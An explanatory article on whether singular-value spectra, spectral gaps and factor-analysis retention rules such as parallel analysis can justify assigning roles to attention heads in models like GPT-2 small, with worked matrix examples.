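# Rank and spectral-gap criteria for attributing roles to attention heads

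## What is a low-rank role, and how is it read from a head's weights?

An attention head is the part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, that moves information from one token (a word or part of a word) to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computations trained networks perform, have named many heads for what they appear to do, such as copying names into the output or suppressing that copying. Some of these labels come from experiments on the running model, and others come from the weights alone. To infer a role from the weights, researchers split a head's weight matrix into simple pieces, rank them by size, keep the few largest and look at the directions those pieces connect. A low-rank role is one that a head performs through only a few of its pieces. Rank and spectral-gap criteria are rules for deciding how many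 pieces to keep, but it is far from obvious that a piece's size is evidence of what it does.

### The residual stream and the two matrices of a head

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For every token, it keeps a vector of d = 768 numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what each layer adds available to later layers unless something cancels it.

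A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices each have shape 64 × 768, and the output matrix has shape 768 × 64, where 64 is the head dimension d_h. The query matrix turns the stream of the receiving token into 64 numbers, and the key matrix does the same for that token and every earlier one. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of 64, is an attention score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors with those weights, expands the average to 768 numbers with the output matrix, and adds the result to the receiving token's stream.

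Only products of these matrices matter to the rest of the model, so Elhage and colleagues multiply them in pairs:

```
QK matrix:  W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K    (768 × 64)(64 × 768) → 768 × 768
OV matrix:  W_OV = W_O W_V     (768 × 64)(64 × 768) → 768 × 768
```

For a receiving token x_i and an attended token x_j, the score before scaling is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. If the head put all its attention on x_j, it would add W_OV x_j to the stream. The QK matrix therefore determines which tokens the head takes information from, and the OV matrix determines what it adds to the stream. There is also a practical reason to analyse these products instead of the separate weight matrices. Multiplying the query weights by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and the key weights by the compensating inverse can change the singular values of both matrices, but the model behaves identically.

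This description is simplified. Queries and keys in GPT-2 also have constant offsets. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) includes them by appending a 1 to every token vector, which enlarges the QK matrix to 769 × 769 but keeps its rank at 64 or below. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector before it enters the head, and Elhage and colleagues can fold all of this into the weights except one scale factor per token. Many later models also rotate queries and keys according to position, so a head has a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens.

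### Rank and singular components

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A head's QK and OV matrices have 589,824 entries each, but everything passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so their rank cannot exceed 64. Every head is therefore low-rank by construction, and this alone doesn't show what role it has. The more interesting claim is that only a handful of those 64 directions account for the head's behavior.

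The singular value decomposition makes "of the 64" precise. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, and for a head the sum has at most 64 terms:

```
W = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄ u₆₄ v₆₄ᵀ
```

The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the v's. The singular values σ are never negative and run from largest to smallest. Each term is a singular component. When the OV matrix acts on a token vector x, component k reads direction v_k by taking its dot product with x, multiplies the result by σ_k, and writes to the stream by adding that much of u_k. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) stress in *Talking Heads* that the output of a single component therefore always lies on one line, and the input determines only how far from zero it falls and on which side. (They number components from 0, so their "8.6.2" is component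 3 of head 8.6.) *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the same reading to the heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but swaps the letters u and v.

A component of the QK matrix has two read directions, u_k and v_k, and no write direction. It adds σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j) to the attention score, so it raises the score when the receiving token x_i lines up with u_k and the attended token x_j lines up with v_k, or when each token points opposite to its read direction.

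A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the stream were 3 wide and the head dimension were 2, and a head had this OV matrix:

```
    ⎡ 2.2  4.1  3.8 ⎤
W = ⎢ 1.4  2.2  1.6 ⎥
    ⎣ 1.6  3.8  4.4 ⎦

σ₁ = 9      v₁ = (1, 2, 2)/3      u₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3
σ₂ = 0.9    v₂ = (2, 1, −2)/3     u₂ = (1, 2, −2)/3
σ₃ = 0
```

The rank is 2, as the inner width requires. Component 1 alone gives a matrix with rows (2, 4, 4), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 4), and every entry is within 0.4 of the corresponding entry of W. The energy (the sum of squared singular values) is 81 + 0.81, and component 1 holds 99 per cent of it, so most people would call this a one-component head.

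The singular values come from the weights and contain no information about the inputs. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2) have equal length. The first lies along v₁ and gives the output (18, 9, 18). The second lies along v₂ and gives the output (0.9, 1.8, −1.8), to which component 1 contributes nothing. If the tokens this head receives in practice all resembled the second vector, the component with 99 per cent of the energy would contribute little or nothing to the output.

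### The named roles, in one sentence

Most of the roles that recur in this literature come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small scores the correct name above the other one 99.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Five of the classes matter most here. Heads are labelled by layer and head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

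| Role | Main heads | Acts at | Attends to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | which token came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the earlier "John" |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that turns name movers away from "John" |
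| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | the name itself, as a prediction |

The evidence for these labels is uneven, which matters if they are used as an answer key. It is strongest for the name movers. Using path patching, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its value on a sentence about three unrelated names, and found that replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 hurt performance most. They then passed names directly through these heads' OV matrices. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

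For the duplicate-token heads, Wang and colleagues relied on path patching and attention patterns on random text, but they did not check whether the QK matrix detects matching tokens or whether the OV matrix copies positions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, recomputed the scores for this class and replaced head 0.10, which Wang and colleagues had called a "fuzzy" case, with head 0.5.

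A role name can also cover more than one signal, so one label need not correspond to one direction. The inhibition heads send the name movers both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and when Wang and colleagues inverted or scrambled the two separately, position had more than twice the effect. A head's role also depends on how later heads use its output. Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads as completing repeated sequences, so that after A B … A they predict B. In this task, the same heads mainly point to the earlier "John".

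### Reading a role from components

In principle, multiplying a head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a complete table of the head's direct effects on the output. Each entry shows how much attention to one token raises or lowers the prediction of another. Elhage and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries per head, which is too many to read. They suggested that a suitable matrix decomposition might summarise it, although their own test for copying uses eigenvalues instead.

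Singular components are one such summary. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses the common method of multiplying each singular vector of the OV matrix by the embedding matrix and listing the tokens with the highest scores. If first names top the lists for both the reading and writing directions of a component, name copying is a sensible guess for its role.

The recipe works well for name movers because they write directly to the output. It works much less well for inhibition heads, which write to the queries of later heads. Much of what they write encodes position, which a list of words does not show. For these heads, one has to compare the direction a component writes with the directions a later head reads, as Merullo and colleagues did when they traced the inhibition signal to one or two components per head. Both approaches need a cut-off to decide which components to examine.

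### Three claims that need different evidence

The claims "this component stands out", "this head has one main component" and "this component does the copying" are separate, though it is easy to infer each from the one before.

A component is not noise if its singular value is larger than a stated null model, a random matrix of suitable shape and scale, would plausibly produce. This can be tested from the weights alone, without running any text through the network. The conclusion is only as reliable as the choice of random matrix, and it doesn't show whether anything uses the component. In the example above, both components might be far from noise while the inputs activate only one of them.

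Whether a head uses k components depends on both its weights and its inputs. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, explain how a large QK component can be useless. If all the attended tokens have the same projection onto v_k, the component adds the same amount to every score in the row. Softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs, so the attention weights do not change, however large σ_k is. They therefore rank components by singular value multiplied by how much real tokens vary along the component's two directions. On the question-answering model RoBERTa-base, ranking by singular value alone did far worse than this ranking, even though it kept about ten more components per head. When they truncated layers 4 to 7, the model scored 20.7 on one dataset with the singular-value ranking and 59.8 with the ranking that used data, compared with 70.8 for the intact model.

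Even with data, k depends on how much importance one is willing to discard. In the last four layers of the same model, Sanyal and colleagues kept on average 49, 38 or 29 of 64 components as they raised the discarded share from 10 to 30 per cent. The score on a second dataset barely changed (83.2, 83.1 and 82.9, against 83.0 for the intact model). At least for that task, all three counts are defensible estimates of how many components the head uses.

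Franco and Crovella get much smaller numbers because they count only the components that matter for one pair of tokens in one sentence. The largest set of components whose contributions to the attention score sum to zero or less counts as noise. This typically leaves 20 components or fewer, and often 2 or 3, but the selection changes with the input. They add that their method does not need the QK matrix itself to be close to low-rank. A head could have a flat spectrum and still use very few components at a time, so a count for one input should not be treated as a property of the head.

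Functional attribution is the claim that a component performs a named role, and supporting it requires interventions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention patterns are not enough, citing work that found them a poor guide to causal importance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usual terms: a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. On this account, a label such as "this head implements copying" is correct if interventions on the described process have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

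Removal experiments alone can mislead in both directions. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. That result alone would suggest that name movers hardly matter. The opposite error is to infer a head's role from a large drop. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates causal relevance from causal role on these grounds and cites an example from neuroscience. Silencing a brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption reflects the shock to downstream circuits as well as the region's own function.

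As a remedy, it proposes stating the operation first and then testing predictions that rival accounts would not share. If a component of an inhibition head means "avoid the earlier position", strengthening it should move the name mover's attention off the first name, whichever name that is. If it means "avoid John", strengthening it should move attention off John, wherever that name appears. Zeroing the component could produce the same drop under both accounts. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) is similarly strict. It requires a component to pass matched interventional tests before it is given a role label, even if the component matters to behaviour, the relevant information can be decoded from it, and its ablation can be reversed.

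### The three families of criteria

Retention rules are criteria for how many components to keep. They come from factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many measured variables by a few hidden ones. A noise edge, a concept from random matrix theory, is the largest squared singular value expected from a matrix of pure noise. Effective-rank measures summarize a spectrum as a single number for how widely its energy is spread across components.

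All the criteria in the three families use only the singular values and, in some cases, the dimensions of the matrix. That is enough to address whether a component differs from noise, and it may help determine how many components matter, but it can't determine what a component does. For example, rotating the output of the 3 × 3 matrix above by any angle changes the directions the head writes to, but the singular values remain 9, 0.9 and 0, so every criterion gives the same result.

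## What does a spectral gap guarantee, and where do current cut-offs come from?

If the gap between the first and second singular values of a head's matrix is large enough, the first component keeps nearly the same direction when the weights change slightly. This guarantee comes from perturbation theory, which studies how singular values and vectors respond to small changes in a matrix. It is useful because a name for the component would be of little use if one more training step could overturn it. However, the guarantee does not show that the component is a real unit of the head, and most of the cut-offs that researchers apply to attention heads are not based on it.

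### How far a direction can turn

The two standard theorems date from 1970 (Davis and Kahan) and 1972 (Wedin), as Yu, Wang and Samworth recount in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014). The Davis–Kahan theorem covers symmetric matrices and the gaps between their eigenvalues, and Wedin's theorem extends this to general matrices, using gaps between singular values. *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) clearly compares the two. A head's QK and OV matrices are square but not usually symmetric, so Wedin's theorem is the one that applies.

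Let W be the original matrix and E the change, so that the new matrix is W + E. The size of the change, written ‖E‖, is the largest singular value of E, which is the most that E can stretch a vector of length one. The first k write directions of W span a subspace: a line if k is 1, a plane if k is 2. Let θ be the largest angle between this subspace and its counterpart in W + E. In the form that Wang (2024) gives in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations*, the theorem is:

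```
sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / gap        where gap = σ_k(W) − σ_{k+1}(W + E), if positive
```

The same bound holds for the read directions. The gap in this bound is the difference between a singular value from before the perturbation and one from after it, so it can't be computed from W alone. But by Weyl's inequality, no singular value can move by more than ‖E‖, so the gap is at least σ_k − σ_{k+1} − ‖E‖, with both singular values taken from W.

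The first read direction is the input direction that the matrix stretches most. If the gap is small, the matrix stretches another direction almost as much, and a small change to the matrix can make some mixture of the two the most stretched direction instead.

### A wide gap and a narrow one

Suppose a matrix has singular values 5 and 1, and the weights change by ‖E‖ = 0.2. The second singular value can rise to at most 1.2, so the gap is at least 3.8. This means sin θ is at most 0.2/3.8, or 0.053, and the first direction turns by no more than about 3 degrees. A list of the tokens closest to this direction would look much the same before and after. The version by Yu and colleagues, which uses only the singular values of the original matrix, gives a looser bound of about 10 degrees.

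Now suppose the singular values are 1.05 and 1.00. The same change could lift the second value to 1.20, above the original first value, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The danger is real and not just a weakness of the proof. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) has a two-by-two example that, with these numbers, becomes:

```
W = ⎡ 1.05  0    ⎤    E = ⎡ −0.025  0.025 ⎤    W + E = ⎡ 1.025  0.025 ⎤
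    ⎣ 0     1.00 ⎦        ⎣  0.025  0.025 ⎦            ⎣ 0.025  1.025 ⎦
```

Here ‖E‖ is 0.035. The singular values of W + E are still exactly 1.05 and 1.00, but the first direction has turned by 45 degrees, from (1, 0) to (1, 1)/√2. Swapping the two diagonal entries of W is a change of size 0.05, and it turns the first direction by 90 degrees. A perturbation of 0.2 is therefore more than enough to point the first direction anywhere in the plane.

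If (1, 0) promoted first names and (0, 1) promoted cities, an analyst would call component 1 of W a name component. In W + E, component 1 promotes names and cities equally, and component 2 promotes one while suppressing the other. An analyst could not detect this difference from the singular values. To guarantee that the first direction stays within 3 degrees of its original position, the change to W would have to be smaller than 0.0025, which is 0.25% of the singular values.

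The plane spanned by the two directions can be stable even when each direction is unstable. If a third component has singular value 0.1 and the weights change by 0.05, enough to swap the first two components completely, the third value can rise to 0.15 at most. That leaves a gap of 0.85 below the pair, so the plane tilts by less than 4 degrees. Tran and Vu (2025) note in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* that a leading subspace is well defined whenever there is a gap below it, even if some singular values inside it are equal. In such a case it would be safer to name the plane than the individual directions.

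A drop after the fifth singular value guarantees only that the first five components are stable as a group. For component 3 to be stable on its own, its singular value must also be well separated from those of components 2 and 4. Researchers who keep five components because of the drop therefore can't rely on it when they name each one separately.

### Which perturbation?

The theorem compares the gap with ‖E‖, so we can't judge whether a gap is large until we define E. In statistics, E is usually sampling error, because the analyst sees a noisy matrix and wants the directions of the true one. A trained head has no sampling error in this sense, since its weights are known exactly. The analyst instead has to choose E as a change to the weights after which the head's role label should still apply, such as the change from further training, fine-tuning or rounding the weights to fewer digits.

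*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) takes E to be the change in a weight matrix over one training step. Fine-tuning is a stronger test. *From Weights to Concepts* fine-tuned CLIP on three image datasets (flowers, pets and birds), both by updating the weights directly and with LoRA, which adds a small low-rank update. The singular vectors of the OV matrices stayed very similar in every case. This is encouraging, but the comparison gave only one similarity score per head, which could hide some mixing among a few components with nearly equal singular values.

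Wedin's bound is also a worst-case bound. Tran and Vu calculate that the gap must be about 157 times ‖E‖ for the classical theorem to guarantee an error below 0.01. Random changes usually cause smaller errors. A random symmetric 768 × 768 matrix with entries of variance 1 has a norm of about 55, but it typically pushes one fixed direction towards another by only about 1. Tran and Vu use this to prove a bound that can stay small when the gap is only a few times ‖E‖, provided the change is not strongly correlated with the original matrix.

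This may not help much with attention heads. Wang proves a similar result for Gaussian noise, but the gap it requires grows with the rank of the original matrix. For a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 2, the required gap is roughly 6 times the standard deviation of the noise. For rank 64, the rank of a typical GPT-2 head, it is roughly 540 times the standard deviation, or about ten times the size of the noise matrix. Training updates also depend on the current weights, so it is risky to assume they are unrelated to the singular vectors.

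### Stability is not importance

A sufficiently large gap therefore justifies talking about "the first direction" or "the leading plane" as a definite object. It doesn't guarantee that the model uses that object, though in one setting the model does. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a one-head toy model whose features (directions that each represent one property of a token) they could observe directly. They trained the head to attend when the receiving token had one particular feature and the attended token had another. The resulting QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose two read directions lined up with the two features, so in this model the gap does identify the head's role.

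They then gave a head 20 such pairs of features, with target attention scores that declined in equal steps. The singular vectors again matched the features, and the singular values followed the targets. The unequal targets probably help, because if two pairs mattered equally, their singular values would tend to coincide and the decomposition could return any mixture of the two. So even in a model where components match features, singular vectors are least able to separate functions that are equally important.

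In trained language models, the link between a component's size and its use is much weaker. Franco and colleagues examined Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the same task of completing a sentence with the indirect object. For each relevant head, they subtracted the average attention score of the other tokens from a token's own score, then split the difference into contributions from the QK components. As in Franco and Crovella's earlier work, a few components typically supplied most of this difference, but these often had some of the smallest singular values. They also rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values fixed. This left every gap unchanged, but the concentration in a few components disappeared, so the gaps alone cannot explain it.

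A gap also does not show that the components below it are noise. In the matrix with singular values 5 and 1, the second direction is perpendicular to the first, so the gap limits its rotation to the same 3 degrees. Calling the smaller component noise would require a null model, which Wedin's theorem does not provide.

### Cut-offs in current use

Most published cut-offs are conventions. They are often harmless for describing or compressing a matrix, but they matter when someone then uses the retained components to assign a role to a head.

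Some cut-offs are set at a fixed share of a matrix's energy. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, studied a language model with 114 million parameters in which all the heads of a layer share one compressed representation for their keys and values. They found that the compression matrix needed, on average, about 59 of its 128 singular values to reach 99 per cent of its energy, and 17 to reach 90 per cent. They give no reason for preferring 99 per cent, although their claim that the model uses only 46 per cent of its capacity depends on it. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, is more careful and reports results for the QK matrices of five models at 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent. Lee's main conclusion, that the weights need many more components than the attention scores they produce on real text, holds at all four cut-offs.

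Energy is a mathematically sound criterion for compression, because keeping the top k components gives the closest possible matrix of rank k, and the discarded energy is exactly the squared error. But the criterion treats all inputs alike and does not ensure that the cut falls at a gap. If the spectrum is nearly flat, as Lee finds for QK matrices, the 90 per cent cut-off will probably fall between two almost equal singular values. Even the whole subspace spanned by the retained components could then be unstable.

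It is hard to find a published analysis of head weights that cuts wherever the ratio of neighbouring singular values, σ_k/σ_{k+1}, exceeds a stated number. The closest case is *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024), which studied attention patterns in untrained networks and removed outliers by hand at the largest difference between singular values. Removing the extra outliers did little better than removing only the largest one.

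Ratios are also a problem because Wedin's theorem depends on differences between singular values. Singular values of 0.02 and 0.01 have a ratio of 2, but a change of size 0.05 can mix their directions freely. Values of 5 and 4 have a ratio of 1.25, yet the same change turns the leading direction by about 3 degrees at most. A ratio is a sensible measure only if the expected perturbation shrinks along with the singular values.

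One way to choose a cut-off is to plot the singular values in order and cut at the visible elbow, where the curve bends. Factor analysts call this the scree test. S and colleagues describe a rapid decay after the first 20 to 30 components in every layer, but they do not use it as a formal cut-off. Depending on the convention, one could report 17 components, 20 to 30, or 59 for the same set of matrices in their paper, and the spectra do not determine which is right.

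**A fixed top k.** *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), also by Lee, reports that the top 20 components of a head's attention scores hold 98 per cent of the variance for texts of 256 tokens, and 96 per cent for texts of 512 to 1,024. The number 20 is just a convenient place to read the curve. In the later paper, Lee tests how much truncation changes the attention weights by summing the absolute differences, which gives 0 for identical weights and 2 for weights that do not overlap. The median was 0.31 to 0.46 with 10 components, 0.18 to 0.29 with 20, and 0.05 to 0.14 with 40. With 20 components, the truncated scores kept at least 96 per cent of the variance, so losing a little variance can still shift attention noticeably.

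Merullo and colleagues chose components of inhibition heads by hand and supported the choice with interventions. *From Weights to Concepts* describes all 64 components of each CLIP head in words, without any spectral cut-off, and uses a language model to select the components whose descriptions are relevant to a task. One test used photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird on land. Removing the components whose descriptions concerned backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 45.1 per cent. This result supports the selection much better than a bend in the singular-value curve would, and the selection did not depend on the size of the singular values.

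Some researchers select components by training a mask instead of using the spectrum. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) looks for the QK components that let a model pick out list items of a given kind, such as fruits. The method runs the model on two prompts and transplants part of a head's query from one run into the other. The mask has an on–off switch for each component, and training adjusts the switches to find which components must be transplanted for the task. *Beyond Components* (2025) also learns masks over singular directions, for both QK and OV matrices. In head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, it finds that the sixth direction most consistently raises attention to names and places. A rule that kept only the top five would have missed it. However, a learned mask is specific to the task and the training objective, so it cannot give a general count of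 the components that a head uses.

### Other quantities called a spectral gap

Work on transformers also uses "spectral gap" in at least two senses that don't concern neighbouring singular values of a head's weights. Lee uses it for the difference in effective rank between a QK matrix and the attention scores computed from it. The two ranks differ by a factor of 5 to 25 in the five models.

Nait Saada and colleagues use "spectral gap" for a property of the attention matrix, which has one row and one column per token and contains the attention weights after softmax. Each row sums to one, so the matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 whatever the head has learned. They consider a network at initialisation, when the query and key weights are still random, and assume that the input tokens are perpendicular vectors of length one. They prove that as the number of tokens T grows, the largest singular value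 approaches 1 and the second shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 makes the second about ten times smaller.

This gap arises because the attention matrix of an untrained head is a uniform matrix, with 1/T in every entry, plus small random deviations. The uniform part has rank one and replaces every token with the same average. As T grows, this makes the representations of different tokens more alike, a failure that Nait Saada and colleagues call rank collapse in width. They fix it by subtracting 1/T from every entry, which removes the gap. Because this kind of gap comes from random networks, it cannot be evidence of a learned role.

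After training, attention matrices differ from head to head. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) measured their stable rank, which is the total energy divided by the energy of the largest component, on 12 documents of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer of GPT-2, the highest stable rank of any head was about four times the lowest. But an attention matrix depends on the text as well as the head. Its singular vectors assign a number to each position in that text and are not directions in the residual stream, so they cannot show what a head reads or writes there.

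## Can retention rules from factor analysis be applied to weights?

Of the classical retention rules, only parallel analysis is still informative when applied to a head's weights. It compares a matrix with randomly scrambled versions of itself. The other rules lose either their threshold or their justification, because they assume a table whose rows are independent samples, and the rows of a trained weight matrix are not samples.

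Charles Spearman began factor analysis in 1904 with such a table: the scores of n students on p tests. Spearman explained the correlations between the tests by a hidden skill that they share. With r skills, the model is:

```
x_ij = η_i1 λ_j1 + … + η_ir λ_jr + ε_ij      (student i, test j)
X    = S + N                                 (the whole n × p table)
```

Here η_ik is the student's level of skill k, λ_jk is how much test j depends on that skill, and ε_ij is noise. The skills contribute the matrix S, which has rank r, and the noise contributes N. A retention rule estimates r from X alone. Most rules use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the p variables. If the analyst first rescales every column of X to mean zero and variance one, these eigenvalues equal the squared singular values of X divided by n, and they add up to p.

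### Five rules and their reasons

Henry Kaiser's 1960 rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one. If the variables were unrelated in the whole population, every eigenvalue would be one. A component with an eigenvalue below one also explains less variance than a single variable. Kaiser also argued that a component can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores, only if its eigenvalue exceeds one. Kanyongo (2006), in *The Influence of Reliability on Four Rules*, reports Norman Cliff's reply that this argument misapplies a formula for test scores, and that a component's reliability depends on how reliable the measurements are, which cannot be determined from its eigenvalue.

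A more practical problem with Kaiser's rule is sampling error. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, explain that chance correlations push about half of the sample eigenvalues above one even when the variables are unrelated. With 300 cases and 10 unrelated variables, the largest eigenvalue is expected to be about 1.4.

Raymond Cattell's scree test, from 1966, keeps the components before the elbow in the plotted eigenvalues and discards those on the gentle slope after it as trivial. Some curves have no clear elbow, though, and others have several. O'Connor (2000), in *SPSS and SAS programs for determining the number of components*, notes that even experts often disagree about the same plot.

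John Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, adjusts Kaiser's threshold to account for chance. The analyst generates many random tables with the same n and p but unrelated variables, and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst then keeps components in order, stopping at the first whose eigenvalue doesn't exceed the corresponding random one. In Horn's example of 65 variables and 297 people, according to slides from Psychometrika, 16 eigenvalues were above one but only 9 were above their random counterparts. Horn compared each eigenvalue with the random average, but later users mostly prefer the 95th percentile, because a component of pure noise has about an even chance of exceeding the average.

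Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu introduced the most common version in 1992. It shuffles the entries within each column of the real table independently, instead of simulating new numbers. Shuffling keeps each test's scores but assigns them to random students, so any correlation between tests is accidental. Keeping the real scores matters when the data are far from a normal distribution, which the simulated version usually assumes.

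*Determining the Number of Components from the Matrix of Partial Correlations* (Velicer, 1976) introduced the minimum average partial (MAP) test. The analyst removes the first component from all the variables, correlates the residuals, and averages the squared correlations. The analyst repeats this with the first two components removed, then the first three, and so on, and keeps the number of components that gives the lowest average. The average falls while the removed components are shared by several variables. After that, each further component mainly removes variance from individual variables, which leaves the remaining covariances large relative to the remaining variances, so the average rises. If the average is lowest before any component is removed, the analyst keeps none.

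Seung Ahn and Alex Horenstein proposed an eigenvalue-ratio test in 2013. It divides each eigenvalue by the next and cuts where the ratio is largest, up to a maximum number of components that the analyst sets beforehand. The justification comes from economics, where a factor such as the business cycle affects nearly every variable. As the data table grows, the eigenvalues of such factors grow but the noise eigenvalues do not, so the ratio at the boundary between them eventually exceeds all the others. Jha (2026) recounts in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* that Alexei Onatski had earlier turned Cattell's elbow into a numerical criterion in a similar way, using ratios of neighbouring gaps.

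### How the rules performed

In 1986, William Zwick and Wayne Velicer compared the first four of these rules and Maurice Bartlett's significance test. They built 48 artificial populations with a known number of components and drew 480 sample correlation matrices from them. Parallel analysis and MAP were generally the most accurate. The scree test was usually accurate but variable, and Bartlett's test was less accurate and more variable. Kaiser's rule severely overestimated the number of components, and Kanyongo gives its success rate as 22 per cent.

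Velicer was judging his own rule here, but other researchers have also found parallel analysis accurate. Pedro Peres-Neto and colleagues compared 20 methods in 2005 and ranked parallel analysis and its variants first. O'Connor advises running both of the leading rules, MAP and parallel analysis, because when they err, MAP tends to keep too few components and parallel analysis too many. Dobriban and Owen (2019) report in *Deterministic parallel analysis* that about 65 per cent of the errors parallel analysis made in Zwick and Velicer's study were overestimates.

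Parallel analysis can also retain too few factors. Its random tables contain no factors, which is the right comparison for the first component but not for the second, because the analyst has already accepted that one factor exists. Braeken and van Assen show that this is a problem when factors are correlated and each affects only a few variables. With two factors that correlate at 0.6, and four variables per factor that each load at 0.4, the population eigenvalues are 1.86 and 1.10. The first component absorbs most of what the factors share. Although the second factor is real, chance alone easily produces a second eigenvalue of 1.10 in a sample of 100.

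When researchers name the roles of heads, keeping too many components is probably a worse error than keeping too few. O'Connor warns that keeping too many factors leads researchers to attach too much meaning to trivial ones, and people can find a label for almost any list of top-scoring tokens. But keeping too few may leave out the component that performs the role.

### Why shuffling works

Parallel analysis had little theory behind it until Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved when the shuffled version succeeds. The argument uses the split X = S + N. If the noise columns are independent and the entries within each column are interchangeable, shuffling them produces noise of exactly the same kind. The signal S, on the other hand, depends on the entries lining up across columns, and shuffling breaks this alignment. A small case shows the effect:

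```
     S                         one shuffle of each column of S

 1   1   1   1                  1   1   1  −1
 1   1   1   1                  1  −1  −1   1
−1  −1  −1  −1                 −1   1  −1   1
−1  −1  −1  −1                 −1  −1   1  −1

singular values 4, 0, 0, 0     singular values 2.83, 2, 2, 0
```

Both matrices have energy 16, but shuffling has spread it from one component across three. In a large table, shuffling reduces the largest singular value much further. A rank-one signal with singular value θ has a largest singular value of roughly θ(1/√n + 1/√p) after shuffling, which for 500 cases and 300 variables is a tenth of θ. The shuffled table therefore behaves almost like noise alone, and its largest singular value estimates the noise level.

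Dobriban proves that, as the table grows, parallel analysis keeps every factor whose singular value in the data is above the noise level by a fixed margin and drops every factor whose singular value is below it by a fixed margin. The theorem does not cover factors close to the noise level. In the standard models, these include real factors below a critical strength, because their singular values in the data approach the noise level. Parallel analysis may keep or drop such factors. In Dobriban's simulations, it often kept a factor whose strength was nearly zero.

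Shuffling leaves two kinds of signal intact. If all the entries within each column are equal, every shuffle gives back the same matrix. In ordinary data, analysts remove this signal by subtracting each column's mean. And if a factor affects only one variable, shuffling that variable's column doesn't change the column's size, so the factor looks like noise. A factor doesn't have to affect many variables to be distinguishable from noise, and in one simulation with 300 variables, six were enough.

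### Shadowing and its remedies

Shuffling turns signal into noise, so a very strong factor adds a lot of noise and raises the threshold for every other factor. Dobriban calls this effect shadowing. In one simulation with two factors, both well above the noise, the weaker factor stayed the same while the stronger one grew. Parallel analysis found both until the stronger factor was about four times as large as the weaker, and consistently found only one once it was about six times as large.

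Dobriban and Owen respond in three steps. The first, deterministic parallel analysis, replaces the shuffles with a formula that calculates the noise level from the variance of each column. The formula comes from random matrix theory and uses a generalised form of the Marchenko–Pastur law for the spectrum of pure noise. The method gives the same result every time and is 10 to 15 times faster than using 20 shuffles, but the strong factor still inflates the column variances, so shadowing remains.

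The second step is deflation. After accepting component 1, the analyst subtracts it from the table, recalculates the threshold from what is left, and tests component 2 against the new threshold. In simulations this recovered the shadowed factors, although it kept slightly too many factors on average. Each acceptance lowers the threshold for the next component, so one acceptance can lead to a series of others. Dobriban and Owen's third step guards against this with a higher threshold, which a component passes only if the data are good enough to estimate its directions accurately.

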